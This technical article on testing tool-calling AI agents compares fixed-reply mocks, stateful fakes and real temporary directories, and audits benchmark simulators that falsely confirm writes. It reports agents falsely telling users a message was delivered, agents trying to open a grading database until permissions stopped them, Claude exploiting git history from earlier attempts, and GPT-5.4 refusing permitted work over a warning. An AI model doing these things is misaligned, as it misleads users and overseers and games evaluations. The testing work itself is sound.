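Here P(h) is the chance that the model reaches history *h* on its own. A test with a prepared history measures the second factor for a single *h*, but not P(h). Suppose a model lists the folder in 30% of runs and guesses a file name in the other 70%. A perfect score after a prepared listing applies only to the 30% of runs in which the model lists the folder.

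Moss suggests using real users' conversations as histories. The steps in those conversations did happen, but possibly with a different model. An evaluator could instead record each model's own earlier steps, but then two models would face different cases and their scores would be harder to compare. If the models share a history, the evaluator can also run each one from the start a few times to see how often it reaches the same point on its own.

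### Checking the arguments

The scorers described so far check only tool names. In the Python edition of *Single-Turn Evaluations*, the executor discards a call's arguments if they are not valid JSON (a text format for structured data) but keeps the tool name, so a `delete_file` call with malformed arguments still gets full marks.

The simplest way to check arguments is to validate them against the tool's schema, which specifies their names, their types and which are required. AI SDK sends the schema to the model and uses it to validate the model's calls. It also has a strict mode, off by default, in which providers that support it generate only calls that fit the schema, so a schema check can't distinguish good models from bad ones when strict mode is on.

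The mock's schema also has to match the real tool's. The mock builder in *Multi-Turn Evaluations* treats every argument as text. If the real `list_files` took a number for how many folders deep to look, the mock would present that argument as text, and the evaluation would test the model on a different tool.

A schema can't show whether the agent chose the right file. To check that, the evaluator needs a reference call, such as `write_file(path="report.txt", content="Sales rose in May.")`. Comparing it with the agent's call as plain text would fail on a stray space, so *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses abstract syntax trees. A parser turns each call into a tree with the function name at the top and the arguments below, which removes differences in spacing and punctuation.

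| The model's call | Schema check | Tree comparison |
|---|---|---|
| `write_file( path='report.txt', content='Sales rose in May.' )` | passes | passes |
| `write_file(path="report.txt")` | fails, no content | fails |
| `write_file(path="draft.txt", content="Sales rose in May.")` | passes | fails, wrong file |
| `write_file(path="./report.txt", content="Sales rose in May.")` | passes | fails, unless the reference allows this spelling |

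The last call writes the same file as the reference, so marking it wrong is a false negative. Evaluators can prevent this by listing several acceptable values. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of language models, says that the Berkeley comparison uses the function's documentation and a set of possible answers. Free text is harder to check because nobody can list every good summary of a document. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) uses placeholders for such arguments and for values that depend on an earlier step. It also tries to repair invalid JSON before comparing the calls, so a missing bracket doesn't have to count as a wrong choice of tool.

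The Berkeley matching rules require list items to be in the right order and fail a multi-call task if any call is wrong, according to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025). *UniACE* (2026), which gives the rules to a language-model judge, requires the number of calls to match exactly and treats extra parameters as hallucinated arguments. The agent that listed the folder before reading the draft would score 0 under these rules, compared with 0.67 under F1 and 1 under the all-or-nothing scorer.

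### Why the Berkeley leaderboard added longer tasks

Tree comparison let the Berkeley researchers cover thousands of functions without running them. The early leaderboard also had a category that executed the calls. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) found that the part using real web services was brittle, because some services were unavailable, as with ToolBench, and others limited the number of calls.

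Another early category tested whether a model would correctly call no function when none of those offered suited the user's question. *ChatGLM* reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, scored 59.25 on tree comparison but 45.83 on this category. A test in which every prompt needs a tool would not have revealed this weakness.

According to Salesforce, which worked with Berkeley on an audio version of the benchmark, the leaderboard's second version added functions and prompts from hobbyists and companies, and the third added multi-turn tasks with state-based grading. By then, single-turn tests had become too easy to reveal the main weaknesses of the best models. Patil and colleagues found that these models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances, and reasoning over many steps remained open challenges.

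Tree comparison also works less well for long tasks. *MCPToolBench++* (2025) extends it to whole plans by comparing graphs of which calls depend on which results, but notes that different models tend to take different paths through the same task. State-based grading avoids this problem. Some of the multi-turn tasks also lack a necessary function or argument, as *Notation Matters* describes, so the agent can't succeed just by calling the most similar tool.

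LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results from elsewhere, lists GLM-4.6's scores from the leaderboard's April 2026 edition as 87.56% on the standard tree-comparison tasks and 68.00% on the multi-turn tasks. A model can therefore do well on the first group and still fail about a third of the second. The gap may not be due entirely to the difficulty of working over several turns, because the two groups contain different problems.

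### Rewording a tool description

Single-turn tests work well for comparing two descriptions of the same tool because the evaluator can keep everything else fixed. In *Evals for WebMCP*, a guide for developers whose websites offer tools to AI agents, Kulikowski (2026) recommends checking that a model understands a tool's purpose from its description and schema.

In Moss's course, one participant's test case failed on the prompt "What's in this project? Show me around." The description of `list_files` mentioned only a directory. The participant changed it to "directory or project", ran the test again, and it passed. The new wording plausibly made the difference, but the participant ran the test only once with each description. If the model chose the tool half the time with either wording, a failure followed by a pass would occur in a quarter of such experiments.

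Each run is a single model call, so it is practical to run each case more times. Moss suggests 10 runs per case, or 100 for a failure that keeps coming back. His startup did not allow a change to lower certain scores by more than about 2%. Running nine cases once each is not enough to check a limit like that, because one failure moves the average by 11 percentage points.

The comparison should include cases that need other tools or none, since a broader description may lead the model to call the tool when it shouldn't. *Single-Turn Evaluations* offers the rule of thumb that descriptions are too broad if the model calls forbidden tools and too narrow if it misses expected ones.

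### What happens after the first reply

Even the restraint score covers only one reply. An agent asked to list the folder gets full marks if its first reply doesn't call `delete_file`, though its second reply might.

In the renaming task, a single-turn test that begins with the user's request covers only the listing call. The agent could later miscopy the draft into report.txt, or ignore an error from `write_file` and delete the only copy, and then tell the user that the renaming worked, all without affecting the score. Small error rates also compound over a task. If the agent got each of the four calls right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right in only about 81% of runs.

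The evaluator has to send tool results back to the model to test how an agent uses them, recovers from errors and finishes a task. The executor in *Multi-Turn Evaluations* does this with very little extra code. It runs the loop for up to 20 steps and answers every call with the mock's fixed reply.

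## What do fixed replies hide when the agent edits files over several steps?

Fixed replies hide whether the edits were right. If `read_file` always returns the same text and `write_file` always returns "ok", an agent can destroy a file and get the same replies as an agent that edited it correctly. An agent that reads the file back to check its work will find even a correct edit missing.

Developers often run the full agent loop with mocked tools, as in *Multi-Turn Evaluations*. In one case from *Coding the Eval*, Moss has the user ask the agent to list a source folder and then read the main entry point. The mocked `read_file` returns that file's text for any path, because Moss thinks the path doesn't really matter in this case. All three of his cases scored 100%, but an agent that opened the wrong file would still have received the right text and could also have scored 100%.

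Moss then tried to make a case fail by changing which tool he expected the agent to use, but the score stayed at 100%. His only scorer was a second language model, which judged the agent's output rather than how the agent produced it.

In Moss's cases, the agent only reads files, so their contents don't change and the real tool would also return the same text every time for a given path. The fixed replies start to differ from the real tool's when the agent writes something.

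### Appending a line to notes.txt

Suppose notes.txt has two lines, "Buy paper." and "Call Ana.", and the user asks the agent to add "Book the room." at the end. The agent has only `read_file` and `write_file`. The real `write_file` replaces the whole file, so the agent has to write the old lines as well as the new one.

In the test, `read_file` always returns the two original lines and `write_file` always returns "ok". Two agents might behave as follows.

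| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Result from the mock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads notes.txt | reads notes.txt | the two original lines |
| 2 | writes "Book the room." | writes all three lines | "ok" |
| 3 | tells the user that it added the line | reads notes.txt again | the two original lines |
| 4 | – | writes all three lines again | "ok" |
| 5–20 | – | keeps reading and writing | the same two replies |

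With real tools, agent A would have erased both original lines, and agent B would have had the correct file after step 2. With fixed replies, agent B's check at step 3 returns the old text, so it keeps retrying until it reaches the 20-step limit.

*Multi-Turn Evaluations* has a scorer that measures how many of the expected calls appear in the right order. If the evaluator expects a read and then a write, both agents get full marks. The book's judge receives the task, the names of the tools called, the prepared results and the agent's final text, but not the calls' arguments. Nothing it receives shows that agent A overwrote the file, so this destructive agent passes. Agent B, the careful one, fails because its last reply is another tool call, which leaves no final text to judge.

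Agent A's mistake is also easier to make in the test than in real use. The real tool's description in *File System Tools*, the book's next chapter, includes a warning that writing to an existing file overwrites it, but the mocked tool's description does not.

Agent B might stop after a few attempts instead of repeating itself 20 times, and report that the write had no effect. That report would honestly describe the results it received, but the judge could still mark the task as failed. Developers of real tools also try to prevent pointless retries. For example, Docker's *Filesystem Tool* returns a message saying that a folder is empty, so that the agent doesn't mistake the empty result for a failure and retry with shell commands.

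In *Multi-Turn Evals*, Moss lists getting stuck in a loop among the failures that these tests should catch. Here, though, the mock causes the loop. A developer who blamed the agent might tell it not to check its work, which would raise the score but make the agent worse.

A different fixed reply doesn't help. If `read_file` always returned all three lines, the agent would see at step 1 that the new line was already there and might do nothing. The evaluator could script the old text for the first read and the new text for the second, but an agent that reads twice before writing would get the new text too early. If agent A did check its work, the second read would return all three lines, although the agent had destroyed the first two.

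*File System Tools* contains a task with the same problem. The user asks the agent to create hello.txt with the text "Hello, World!" and read it back to check it. If `read_file` always returned "Hello, World!", the check would succeed no matter what the agent had written.

### Why a better judge doesn't help

Consider a third agent, C, which writes all three lines correctly and stops without checking. It makes the same two calls as agent A, apart from the text that it writes, and ends with the same message to the user. In the notation for states and actions, the mock's result at step *i* is

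oᵢ = c(tool name in aᵢ),

where *c* gives the prepared reply for each tool. The result doesn't depend on the state *s* or on the arguments in *aᵢ*. Agents A and C call the same tools in the same order, so they get identical results at every step. Any grader that reads only the tool names, the results and the final message has identical input for both runs and no basis for scoring them differently. With the real tools, one file would contain one line and the other would contain three.

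A stronger judge model or a hundred repeated runs wouldn't solve this, because the judge's input doesn't contain the information. The judge could tell the two agents apart only if their final messages differed, for instance if agent A reported that it had replaced the old lines. The agents don't have the information either, so agent A can't discover its mistake by reading the file.

Some mocks use the call's arguments in their replies but don't track changes to the files. *Multi-Turn Evaluations* includes a helper whose default reply gives the path and the number of characters written. Agent A would get "Successfully wrote 14 characters to notes.txt" and agent C would get the same message with 35, but a later `read_file` would still return the old text. A grader that read these replies could tell the two runs apart, but the book's judge receives the results prepared for the test case instead.

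*CTE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models predict a software service's replies after a change, shows how such a mock can look accurate on average. In one scenario, 40 calls follow a one-character change to the service's source code. Replaying the unchanged service's replies gets 34 calls right (85%) but gets all six calls that the change affects wrong. Three of those six replies differ only because earlier calls had left the service's counters in a different state. For agent B's first three calls, the mock is right twice but wrong on the one call that would have shown the edit.

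Coding agents make many such calls. According to Moss's *Use Cases for File System Tools*, agents also use files as memory and to store other tools' output. If an agent saves a plan at step 3, it can't read that plan back at step 30 when `read_file` always returns the same text.

### Checking the arguments with a spy

The evaluator can keep the fixed replies and add a spy that logs every call with its arguments. For this task, the test would require a `write_file` call with the path notes.txt and all three lines as its content. Agent A fails this check and agents B and C pass.

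The spy doesn't change what the agent receives, so agent B still reads the old text and still runs out of steps. The evaluator also has to predict the correct arguments. An agent might write the new version to a second file and then replace the original, or add a line break at the end. For this reason, Anthropic found it too rigid to check for a set sequence of tool calls.

Even a perfect match shows only that the agent requested the correct write. In the *Test Doubles* chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, Trenk and Bly call this kind of check interaction testing and point out that it relies on an assumption, such as that a database will save an item if the program calls its save function. If notes.txt were read-only, agent C's call would still match the expected one exactly, but the real file wouldn't change.

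Trenk and Bly accept interaction tests when nothing better is available, but recommend limiting them to functions that change something. In this example, the test would check the agent's write but not how often it reads the file.

After the run, the evaluator could apply the logged writes, in order, to a copy of notes.txt and grade the result. This would correctly fail agent A and show that agent B had produced the right file. But it wouldn't stop agent B from looping, because the agent needed the updated text during the run.

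### The same task with a dictionary

A small stateful fake fixes this. It stores the files in a dictionary, a table that matches each path to its text:

```
files = {"notes.txt": "Buy paper.\nCall Ana."}

read_file(path):
    return files[path], or "File not found" if there is none

write_file(path, content):
    files[path] = content
    return "ok"
```

The symbol `\n` stands for a line break. Agent A's write now replaces the stored text, so the grader finds one line and fails the run. Agent B reads the file back, gets all three lines, tells the user the work is done, and passes in four steps.

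Trenk and Bly give a nearly identical file system as their example of a fake. The Berkeley function-calling leaderboard uses a much larger one in its multi-turn tasks. *RC-GRPO* (2026) describes it as a simulated Linux file system with commands such as `cd`, `grep`, `find` and `mv`. The simulation tracks the current folder as well as the files, and in sample calls from *AsyncTool* (2026), `cd` returns the folder the agent has moved to.

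A dictionary that stands in for the file system reproduces only the behaviour somebody has programmed. For example, an agent may update `notes.txt` by writing to `./notes.txt`. These are the same file on a real disk, but the dictionary stores them as separate entries, so the grader finds the old text under `notes.txt` and fails a correct agent. A fake can also return a success message for a change that it made wrongly or not at all.

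Many agents also have a shell tool, which can edit a file without calling `write_file`. The fake then has to interpret the shell command and apply the change to the same dictionary. An edit can also change the order of the next search result, even when the file names in it stay the same. Gemini CLI's *File system tools reference* describes a search that lists the most recently modified files first, so a faithful fake would have to store the time of every edit.

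### The same task in a temporary directory

Instead of extending the fake, the evaluator can run the real tools in a temporary directory, an ordinary folder created for one run:

```
for each run:
    create an empty folder
    copy the original notes.txt into it
    run the agent with this folder as its working directory
    compare the folder's files with the expected files
    delete the folder
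```

Agent A fails and agent B passes, as they did with the dictionary. An agent that writes to `./notes.txt` now passes too, and shell commands edit the same file that `read_file` reads.

The real directory can also expose mistakes that the dictionary wouldn't. An agent might try to add a line to the end of notes.txt with the shell command `echo "Book the room." >> notes.txt`. Our notes.txt has no line break after "Call Ana.", so the last line becomes "Call Ana.Book the room." A mocked shell that returned a fixed reply would hide this. The grader should compare the whole folder before and after the run, since the agent may have damaged a file not mentioned in the task. *ClawsBench* (2026) similarly compares database states.

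### File behaviour that a mock can miss

Real file systems have many rules that affect whether an edit works. A fixed reply applies none of them, and a dictionary used in place of the file system applies only those its programmer thought of.

- A *relative path* such as notes.txt depends on the current folder. If the agent's shell has moved to an archive folder, the same path refers to a different file. Path formats also differ between operating systems, and Docker's tool rejects a Windows path on a Unix computer.
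- A *symbolic link* is a name that points to another file. If notes.txt links to a file shared by a whole team, writing to it changes the team's file, while deleting it removes only the link.
- *Permissions* may allow an agent to read a file but not to change it. On Linux, the right to delete a file normally comes from its folder, so an agent that can't write to notes.txt may still be able to delete it and create a new one. It would then have bypassed a protection that somebody may have set on purpose.
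- An *encoding* is the rule for turning stored bytes into characters. The tools in *File System Tools* assume an encoding called UTF-8. If the file contains "Café" in the older Latin-1 encoding, the agent sees a replacement mark instead of "é". Writing the old lines back then damages a word that the agent never meant to change.
- *Truncation* means that the agent receives only part of a long file. Docker's tool can return a whole file or a range of lines. If an agent reads 100 lines of a 500-line file, adds one and writes the result back, it deletes the other 400.
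- *Recursive deletion* removes a folder and everything in it. PantheonOS's *file editor* requires an extra argument before it deletes a folder that isn't empty. A mock that always returns "deleted" gives the same reply whether the agent removed one file, a thousand or none.
- A *partial write* happens when a tool stops before it has saved all the text. Many tools empty an existing file before writing the new version, so if the disk fills up, notes.txt can end up shorter than it was. *Sandlock* (2026), a tool for confining agents' code, can set a storage limit that produces the ordinary disk-full error.
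- *Concurrent edits* are changes by two people or programs at the same time. If the user adds a line after agent B has read the file but before it writes, the agent's version replaces the user's and the line disappears. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, warn that agents exploring several solutions in parallel can corrupt shared files in this way.

The evaluator has to set up these situations in a new temporary directory by adding the symbolic link, making the file read-only or saving it in Latin-1. The operating system then produces the consequences. For a concurrent edit, a second program has to change the file at the right moment. Permission tests need some care because programs in containers often have administrator rights, which let them bypass most file permissions. Permission errors and damaged data can also test how an agent recovers.

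An evaluator who uses a fake also has to program the consequences of each tool call. *HERA* (2026) has a coding agent write simulated tools, then runs automated checks for unintended writes and for partial updates after failed calls.

### The cost of a disposable directory

An evaluator can restore files from a copy, so the main reason for mocking payments and email is much weaker for files.

Moss mocks the file system in his course because real file operations would take too long and be annoying. He adds that tools that use few resources may not need mocks. Time is a reasonable concern for shell commands that install software or for calls to websites, but copying and reading a few text files takes far less time than a call to a language model.

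Wang and Zheng measured this for larger folders. Their system, BranchFS, uses *copy-on-write*, which means all runs share the original files and BranchFS copies a file only when a run first changes it. Creating a workspace took between 292 and 317 microseconds for folders of 100 to 10,000 files. Discarding one took 890 microseconds after a run had changed 1 megabyte of data. Wang and Zheng put the delay of a model call at 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds, so even the fastest call takes about 300 times as long as creating the workspace.

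Copying every file is slower for a large project. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that coding agents typically work in a git worktree, a separate copy of a project made by the version-control program git. A worktree duplicates files the agent will never change and works poorly for large binary files. *TimeTravelContainer* and *Sandlock* both use copy-on-write instead. *Sandlock* needs no administrator rights. Afterwards, the evaluator can keep the changes, discard them or apply them to the original folder.

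A temporary directory doesn't stop an agent with a shell, or a file tool that accepts any path, from changing files elsewhere on the computer. Even with BranchFS, a symbolic link to an absolute path outside the workspace leads to the original file, and discarding the workspace doesn't undo a message that the agent has sent over the network. If the agent has a shell, the evaluator should therefore put the temporary directory inside a sandbox and control the sandbox's network access.

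Each run also needs a new folder. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history from earlier attempts. A plain folder name such as `project` is better than `overwrite-test`, because user names, workspace paths and directory names can skew an agent's behaviour (Microsoft, 2026).

Major benchmarks already grade work on real files. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real code repository, then runs the project's tests to check that the agent fixed the fault without breaking what already worked. An agent that replaced a source file with only its own new lines, as agent A did with the notes, would probably fail the existing tests. Terminal-Bench includes tasks such as building a Linux kernel from source, which no one could mock convincingly with fixed replies. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) gives agents a real file system and terminal, plus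 everyday applications such as a calendar, and grades the final state.

### Guidance from ordinary software testing

Trenk and Bly recommend using the real implementation whenever it is fast, deterministic and simple to set up. A temporary directory with one text file meets all three conditions. They report that Google's engineers came to prefer real implementations after years of overusing mocks. The mocked tests were easy to write, but they needed constant maintenance and rarely found bugs.

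Trenk and Bly's own example of a fake, however, is a file system that keeps files in memory because, according to a comment in the code, tests shouldn't need to use the disk. This makes sense for ordinary software, where a developer may run thousands of tests after every small change and short delays add up. They suggest that an extra second per test may be reasonable for five tests but not for 500. In an agent test, the model takes up most of the running time, so avoiding the disk saves little.

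Meszaros accepts a fake that leaves out whatever the test doesn't need. For an ordinary program, the developer can tell what the test needs by reading the code to see which functions it calls. An agent might use a relative path in one run and a shell command in the next, so the evaluator can't know in advance which details of the file system will matter. This is a reason to use the real file system.

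### Where fixed replies are enough

Fixed replies are still useful in regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Anthropic says such tests should have a pass rate near 100%, so that a drop signals a problem. Because fixed replies are the same in every run, a change in the tools can't cause the drop.

*Eval Passed, With All Tools Mocked*, an article on a personal blog, recommends running tests with fixed replies on every proposed code change. These tests would check qualities such as tone, refusals and answer format, and would strictly check the arguments of tool calls. The article also proposes running 5 to 20 scenarios with real tools on a schedule. It estimates that 200 cases might take 90 seconds with mocks and 40 minutes with real tools, but gives no source. The estimate also covers calls to outside services, which tests on local files don't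 need.

A fixed reply works well for the question "What is the first line of notes.txt?" The test can require a call to `read_file` with the right path, return the two lines and check that the answer is "Buy paper." If the task is instead "Add a line and tell me how many there are now", the agent may need to read the file after changing it, so the test needs at least the dictionary.

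## Can a simulated service report a change it never made?

A stateful fake, which keeps its own data, can report a change it never made because one piece of its code changes the data, another writes the reply, and nothing forces the two to agree. For example, `write_file` can return "ok" whether it saved all of the text, half of it or none. A September 2026 audit of four published benchmarks found several simulated tools that return a success message after making only part of the promised change or none of it. In a medical benchmark, the orders that agents place never reach the patient's record.

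Developers can look for such errors by comparing the fake with the real service. If no real service exists, or they can't access it, they can compare the fake's behaviour with its description.

### Five office services on local databases

*ClawsBench* tests office agents on imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. In one of its 44 tasks, the agent reads a rota in Docs, checks the calendar for holidays, reads a discussion in Slack and posts the updated rota there. Each imitation is a separate program with its own SQLite database, stored in a single file. The agent sends the program the same web requests it would send to Google or Slack. The program changes the database and returns a reply in the real service's format.

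The grader compares the database before and after each task, so false reports from the agent don't affect the grade. For example, two models received an error because a Slack channel didn't exist. They sent their message to Slack's built-in bot instead, which the database shows, but told the user that they had delivered it to the right person.

The agent must not be able to open the database directly, or it could read the answers and change the result. Some agents tried to open it by looking up the services' addresses, then trying a database program that the developers had not installed, and then using Python, but the file's permissions blocked them. They then went back to ordinary requests. No agent opened the database in any of the 7,224 runs.

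To make the imitations accurate, the developers followed the same four steps for every service:

1. A script sends requests to a real account and saves each request with its reply. The five services have 169 of these pairs.
2. The developers compare the mock's replies with the saved ones, including the names of the fields, the types of the values and the effects of each change.
3. They turn the comparisons into automated tests, 328 in total.
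4. A coverage file records which operations the mock supports and which of them have saved pairs and tests.

The comparison revealed 11 classes of bug that kept recurring. The table lists them from the most frequent to the least.

| What the bug affected | How the mock differed from the real service |
|---|---|
| Reply to a change | The mock returned the whole item, but the real service returns only a few fields. |
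| Missing values | The mock returned an empty field that the real service leaves out. |
| Format options | The mock didn't change the fields to suit the requested format. |
| Empty collections | The mock represented an empty list differently. |
| Default values | The mock returned every field, but the real service omits those at their default value. |
| Lists | The mock returned full details of each item in a list. |
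| Subtypes | The mock ignored differences within a type, such as the different fields of system labels and user labels. |
| Default items | The mock lacked items that every real account contains. |
| Nesting | The mock flattened or missed inner levels of the reply. |
| Side effects | The mock changed the stored data in the wrong way. |
| Computed values | The mock stored a value that the real service calculates each time. |

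Most of these bugs affect the form of the reply (the observation function *O*). Only the wrong side effects, which rank tenth, are errors in the transition function *T*. The developers also logged 65 quirks, behaviours of the real services that surprised them, ranging from 9 in Drive to 16 in Docs. A developer who wrote a mock from the documentation alone would probably have missed many of these quirks.

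The developers fixed all 11 classes before testing any agents, but the mocks still have gaps. Gmail's mock supports 62 operations and has 33 saved pairs, so at least 29 have no real reply of their own to match. Slack's mock supports 45 of the real service's 83 operations. None of the five mocks imitates rate limits, delays or several people working at once. The saved pairs date from March 2026, and the developers would have to capture new ones if Google or Slack changed anything. *ClawsBench* also acknowledges that nobody has compared these mocks with simpler ones, which might have produced the same scores.

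### Fifty calls to a real and a simulated Lark

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, measured how often simulated tools behave like the real ones. Their benchmark imitates personal applications such as Instagram, Notion and Lark, a workplace app with chats and calendars. A language model writes the code of each simulated tool, but the code then runs without the model. They build a tool in three steps:

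1. People write valid calls and run them on the real service through test accounts.
2. A language model turns these into invalid calls, for example by leaving out a required field, exceeding a limit or combining arguments that contradict each other. The researchers run these on the real service too, to collect its error messages.
3. A language model studies the recorded calls and replies and writes a Python program that reproduces them. The program takes the current data and a call, and returns the new data and a reply, so it computes both *T* and *O*.

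For the test, Wang and colleagues took 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools, half of which had succeeded on the real service and half of which had failed. Before each call, they gave the simulator the same data the real tool had held at the time. Otherwise a call might have failed only because a user was missing from the simulator's data. They compared their simulated tools with a version that a model had written from the documentation alone.

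| Measure | Written from documentation | Written from recorded calls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls that the simulator also accepted | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Failed calls that the simulator also rejected | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Overall agreement | 58% | 94% |
| Similarity of the replies' wording (METEOR, from 0 to 1) | 0.32 | 0.87 |

The version written from documentation rejected more than half of the valid calls, which Wang and colleagues attribute to rules the model had invented. An agent tested on it would receive errors for valid calls, and the evaluator might blame the agent.

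The 94% comes from only 50 calls, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%. It covers one of the benchmark's 12 personal applications. Both kinds of measure are based on what the tool returned, not what it stored, so a simulated calendar that returned Lark's exact confirmation but saved no event would get full marks for that call.

### Checking a tool against its own description

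Many simulated services have no real counterpart to compare them with. The phone company in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, doesn't exist, so nobody can capture its replies. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) therefore judge each tool against its own description. They collect everything the agent can read about a tool, including its description, argument schema and returned messages, and use it to write a *contract*, a list of conditions that a program can check. Each condition based on this text quotes the relevant line.

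A test of one call produces four items, (pre, post, args, result), which are the state before the call, the state after it, the arguments and the tool result. In the earlier notation, pre is *s*, post is *s′*, args belong to the action *a*, and result is *o*. The researchers define six classes of defect in terms of these items. The examples in the last column come from a hypothetical mock file system.

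| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom Effect | The result signals success, but post lacks the advertised change. | `write_file` returns "ok" and saves nothing. |
| Unenforced Precondition | The call breaks an advertised condition, but the tool returns no error or changes the state anyway. | The tool should refuse to delete read-only files, but deletes one. |
| Ignored Argument | Post stays the same when an argument that should affect it varies. | `write_file` has an "append" option that makes no difference. |
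| Partial Effect | At least one advertised change happens and at least one doesn't. | A tool for moving files creates the new copy but leaves the old one. |
| Invariant Break | A series of permitted calls leaves the environment in a state that should be impossible. | Two files have the same path. |
| Reset Leak | The state after a reset differs from the initial state. | A file from the last run is still there. |

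The researchers found the first four classes in published benchmarks, but they found Invariant Break and Reset Leak only in tests where they had planted defects.

Their checker starts a fresh copy of the environment for every test call. It tries valid arguments, arguments that break a condition, and sets of arguments that differ in one value. A developer can write a small version of this check for the dictionary that stored notes.txt:

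```
before = copy of files
result = write_file("notes.txt", "Buy paper.")
after  = copy of files

if result is "ok":
    notes.txt must contain "Buy paper."
    every other file must be the same as before
otherwise:
    every file must be the same as before
```

The check copies the dictionary directly instead of calling `read_file`, because that tool might have its own bug, such as returning the last text it was given without opening the file.

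### When is a simplification harmless?

The rule for Phantom Effects makes every fixed-reply `write_file` defective if it is described to the agent as writing a file. Yet evaluators simplify tools on purpose, often for good reasons. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a simplification as harmless if the agent is told about it and as a defect otherwise. A comment in the code, a line in a log or a paragraph in a research paper doesn't count, because the agent never sees it. They reason that a benchmark measures the agent's behaviour, and the agent can act only on what it can read. A developer can repair a defect by making the tool work as described or by correcting the description.

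Correcting the description is easier, but it may change how the agent behaves. *ClawsBench*'s services return a warning that authentication is disabled. GPT-5.4, running in a harness called OpenClaw, refused to continue because of this warning in 39 runs across 21 tasks. In OpenAI's Codex harness, the same model received the same warning and carried on. This isn't a direct test of the principle, because the warning was about security rather than missing changes, but it shows that a truthful remark about a mock can lower an agent's score.

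The principle also doesn't cover people who read a score. If a tool's description stated that orders are never saved, the agent would be correctly informed, but a reader who saw only "90% of orders completed" would still be misled. Bellibatlu and colleagues limit their audit to what the agent is told, because a score has many kinds of reader and there is no fixed text that they all see.

They applied the contracts to 34 tools that should change data: 19 from τ²-bench, seven from AgentDojo, five from MM-ToolSandbox and three from MedAgentBench. They confirmed seven defects in tools and one in a set of graders, with at least one defect in each benchmark. The mildest was in MM-ToolSandbox, where the description of a tool for the payment app Venmo twice mentions an option for sorting the results, but the tool never passes the option on.

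### Medical orders that never reach the record

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks written by physicians and a server with the records of about 100 patients. The server uses FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. An agent reads a record with a GET request and submits an order with a POST request. In 150 of the tasks, the agent only has to find information. The other 150 require an action, such as recording a measurement or referring a patient to a specialist.

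An order goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends a POST request that contains the order.
2. The benchmark's program checks that the order is valid JSON.
3. If it is, the program returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully". It doesn't send the order to the server.
4. After the run, the grader searches the transcript for orders that received this message and checks their contents.

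*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) states that only GET requests go to the server, because it takes about 90 seconds to start. Without writes, the server needs no restart between runs. The paper also states that the program still indicates success to the agent when it attempts a write. But neither the agent's prompt nor the tool descriptions mention this, so by the audit's principle the benchmark has a Phantom Effect.

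The graders miss the absent orders because they never check the record for them. For 60 of the 150 action tasks, the grader uses only the transcript. For the other 90, it also reads the live record, for example to check whether a laboratory result made an order necessary, but it still takes the order itself from the transcript. The grader therefore accepts a confirmation written by the program as evidence that the order was placed.

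A careful agent that looks up its new order won't find it, because GET requests do go to the server. It might then repeat the write, like agent B with notes.txt, and it has only eight rounds to finish the task.

The 12 models that Jiang and colleagues tested had success rates between 0% and 71.33% on the action tasks. These figures measure whether an agent wrote a correct order, not whether any record changed. That can still be worth knowing, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that any published figure is wrong. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, accurately says that it evaluates proposed orders instead of completed actions.

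In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models 1,000 times on 50 of the action tasks. The agents submitted 189 service requests, the type of order used for referrals, and the server held none of them afterwards. To test whether a real server would have accepted the orders, the researchers sent one such order to the real server at two addresses that agents had used. The benchmark reports success for both addresses, but the real server created the order only at the address for service requests and returned an error at the general address.

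None of the 251 runs that passed had used an address that the server would refuse, so no agent in this sample passed because of a false confirmation for an order sent to the wrong place. But agents that used such an address never received the error that might have led them to correct it. The sample is narrow, since both models have fewer than ten billion parameters and ran in a compressed form. The study also has the same first author as the audit, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

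It proposes an easy improvement to the benchmark, which is to relay the server's refusals to the agent and keep simulating its acceptances. A refused order changes nothing on the server, so no restart would be needed. A second version of MedAgentBench improved the agent's prompt and tools but kept the same environment.

Other medical benchmarks do save the orders. *PhysicianBench* (2026) runs a separate FHIR server in a container for each task, and the agent's POST requests create orders there. *FHIR-AgentEval* (Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) runs 43 tasks on a resettable server and checks both the agent's answer and the server's data.

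### Extra data for a suspended phone line

In τ²-bench's simulated phone company, a tool called `refuel_data` adds mobile data to a customer's line and bills the customer. According to its description, the tool checks that the line is active, but the code for that check is commented out, so it never runs.

The audit's checker called the tool on a suspended line and asked for 40 gigabytes. The tool added the data, created a bill for $80 and returned a message that confirmed both. This message is true, unlike MedAgentBench's confirmation. The tool should have refused the request, so the fault belongs to the class of Unenforced Preconditions.

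An agent would trigger the defect only by adding data to a line that isn't active, and none of the benchmark's reference solutions do this. The full task file has 2,285 phone-company tasks, and the reference solutions for 1,120 of them call `refuel_data`. To find out how the grader would handle a purchase on a suspended line, Bellibatlu and colleagues altered these 1,120 solutions to suspend the line before the data purchase and reactivate it afterwards. They then ran every altered solution with the original tool and with a repaired one.

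| Step | Original tool | Repaired tool |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the line | line suspended | line suspended |
| Add data | data added, customer billed | error, nothing changes |
| Reactivate the line | line active | line active |
| Benchmark's verdict | pass in all 1,120 tasks | fail in all 1,120 tasks |

The grader checks the data at the end of the run. With the original tool, the line is active by then and has its extra data, as if the agent had done everything properly. The run fails with the repaired tool because the data is missing. After finding the defect, the researchers wrote their own check, which gave the opposite verdict in every case.

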